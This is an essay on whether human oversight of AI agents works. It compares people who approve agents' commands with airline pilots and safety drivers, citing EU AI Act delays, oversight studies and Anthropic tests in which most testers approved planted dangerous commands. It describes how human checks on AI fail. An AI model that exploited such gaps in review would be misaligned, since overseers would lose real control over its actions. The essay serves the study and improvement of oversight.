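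These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but according to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect a few days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. It also weakens a duty that affects overseers. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, and now they have to take measures to support that understanding.

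Article 14 applies to aviation only indirectly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* says that when the EU makes aviation rules about AI safety components, the act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account". EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to those requirements.

### Does this kind of oversight work?

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe. This definition is good but demanding, because an organisation has to know how much harm there would have been without the overseer, and it cannot learn that from a log of corrections. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

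Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that governance frameworks list what overseers should be able to do but include little about whether anyone can realistically do it at every decision. An agent may produce plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can read them.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 experts in psychology and computer science to supervise an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. The study collected opinions and design ideas, so it can't show which approach would have caught more errors.

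The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro and colleagues' review of over a hundred studies. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports the review's finding that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved performance where people were better than the AI and reduced it where the AI was better. This doesn't show that adding a person to an AI system always does harm, because a combination can do worse than its better member and still beat the weaker one. But it suggests that a human check that helped with one version of a system may not help with a more accurate successor.

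Organisations can test oversight by planting errors and counting how many of them supervisors catch. Airport security already does this by adding false images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. These tests cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS had the same limit.

### Pilots and AI overseers compared

| | Airline pilots | Safety drivers and remote helpers | People who approve an agent's actions |
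|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Pilot's licence and a qualification for the aircraft type | Usually a driving licence, plus company training | None |
| Practice with failures | Regular simulator sessions | Varies by company | Usually none |
| Reports of caught errors | Protected reporting schemes and flight recorders | Some takeover counts | Company logs, rarely public |
| Time to act | Seconds to hours | Often seconds, more if the car can stop safely | No limit before approval, very little if the agent runs freely |
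| Systems per person | One aircraft for two pilots | One car per safety driver, many per remote helper | One or several agents |
| Can they see the fault? | Usually its effects, though displays can mislead | The road, but not always what the software has misread | The command, but not always its consequences |

On most of these points, the warning from aviation applies more strongly to AI. Airline pilots are licensed, practise emergencies and have a colleague beside them, and they still fail when a fault surprises them. Someone approving an agent's commands may have had no training for it, and there's little reason to think they will be more dependable than a pilot.

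Incident reporting is also weaker for AI systems than for aircraft. An airline crew can report a recovery to a protected scheme, and other airlines can learn from it. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers only events that led to harm, not errors that a person caught in time. Companies can learn a great deal from their own logs, as Anthropic did, but outsiders see only what the company chooses to publish.

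The number of AI systems each person supervises is also increasing, which is worse for safety. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when necessary. No airline would ask one pilot to supervise four aircraft. The comparison is a bit unfair because most programming mistakes don't cause deaths, but the engineer's attention is just as limited as the pilot's.

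Perhaps the most important difference is whether the overseer can recognise the fault. Faas and colleagues cite four things that an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control and the motivation to do the job properly. Uber's safety driver could have seen the road and braked, but was not watching. The two Lion Air crews were watching, but did not know that MCAS existed. A person who approves a command in a programming language she barely knows is more like the Lion Air crews. She can refuse the command, but she may see nothing on the screen that gives her a reason to, and paying closer attention won't help much.

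AI systems also change faster than aircraft. A fleet may fly for decades with much the same equipment, while a developer may replace an AI model within months. The errors that supervisors caught in the old model are then weak evidence about the new one, whose errors may be rarer but of a different kind.

In other ways, supervising an AI agent is easier than supervising an automated aircraft. An agent can wait indefinitely for an answer, but an aircraft in a dive cannot. Still, most of the paid testers approved the dangerous command even though the agent could wait for them. An agent can also stop on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Many of an agent's mistakes can also be reversed. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, though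 Claude made that judgement itself and could see only part of each customer's system.

Testing how well people oversee AI systems is also much easier. Planting a false command takes almost no effort, so a developer can run a thousand trials, whereas the FAA had to guess how 737 MAX crews would do from a handful of real events. The developer can then change the software in every copy at once, without the wait for hundreds of airlines to fit a part.

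However, much of the necessary evidence is missing. Nobody seems to have published how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work, or what happened when they missed them. There is little public data on how well remote helpers perform when several cars need them at once. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. This fits Bainbridge's account of automation, but the evidence for AI agents so far is mostly early studies and self-reports.

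### Is human review still better than none?

However, imperfect review still catches errors. Even Anthropic's testers refused 143 dangerous commands. None of the commands in the test would actually have run, but in real use each refusal would have stopped a dangerous command. An overseer may also notice that the whole task is a bad idea, which checking commands one at a time would not reveal. Adding a reviewer to an otherwise unchanged system will usually help.

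But organisations seldom face exactly that choice. Wilson and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Ben Green that oversight policies can legitimise flawed algorithms, because the promise of a human check makes them seem acceptable. Even a small increase in use can cancel the benefit of the check. A reviewer who stops 13.6% of dangerous actions lets 86.4% through. If a company gives the agent more freedom because there is a reviewer, and the agent then attempts 16% more dangerous actions, about as many will get through as with no reviewer.

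In Anthropic's test, adding the human check to the automatic one would have cut missed commands from 116 to 110. The same people might have done more good by reviewing fewer things more carefully, such as the agent's plan or the few actions that can't be undone. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Similarly, the engineer with several sessions running turns the automatic mode off when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, and he reads each review before it goes out.
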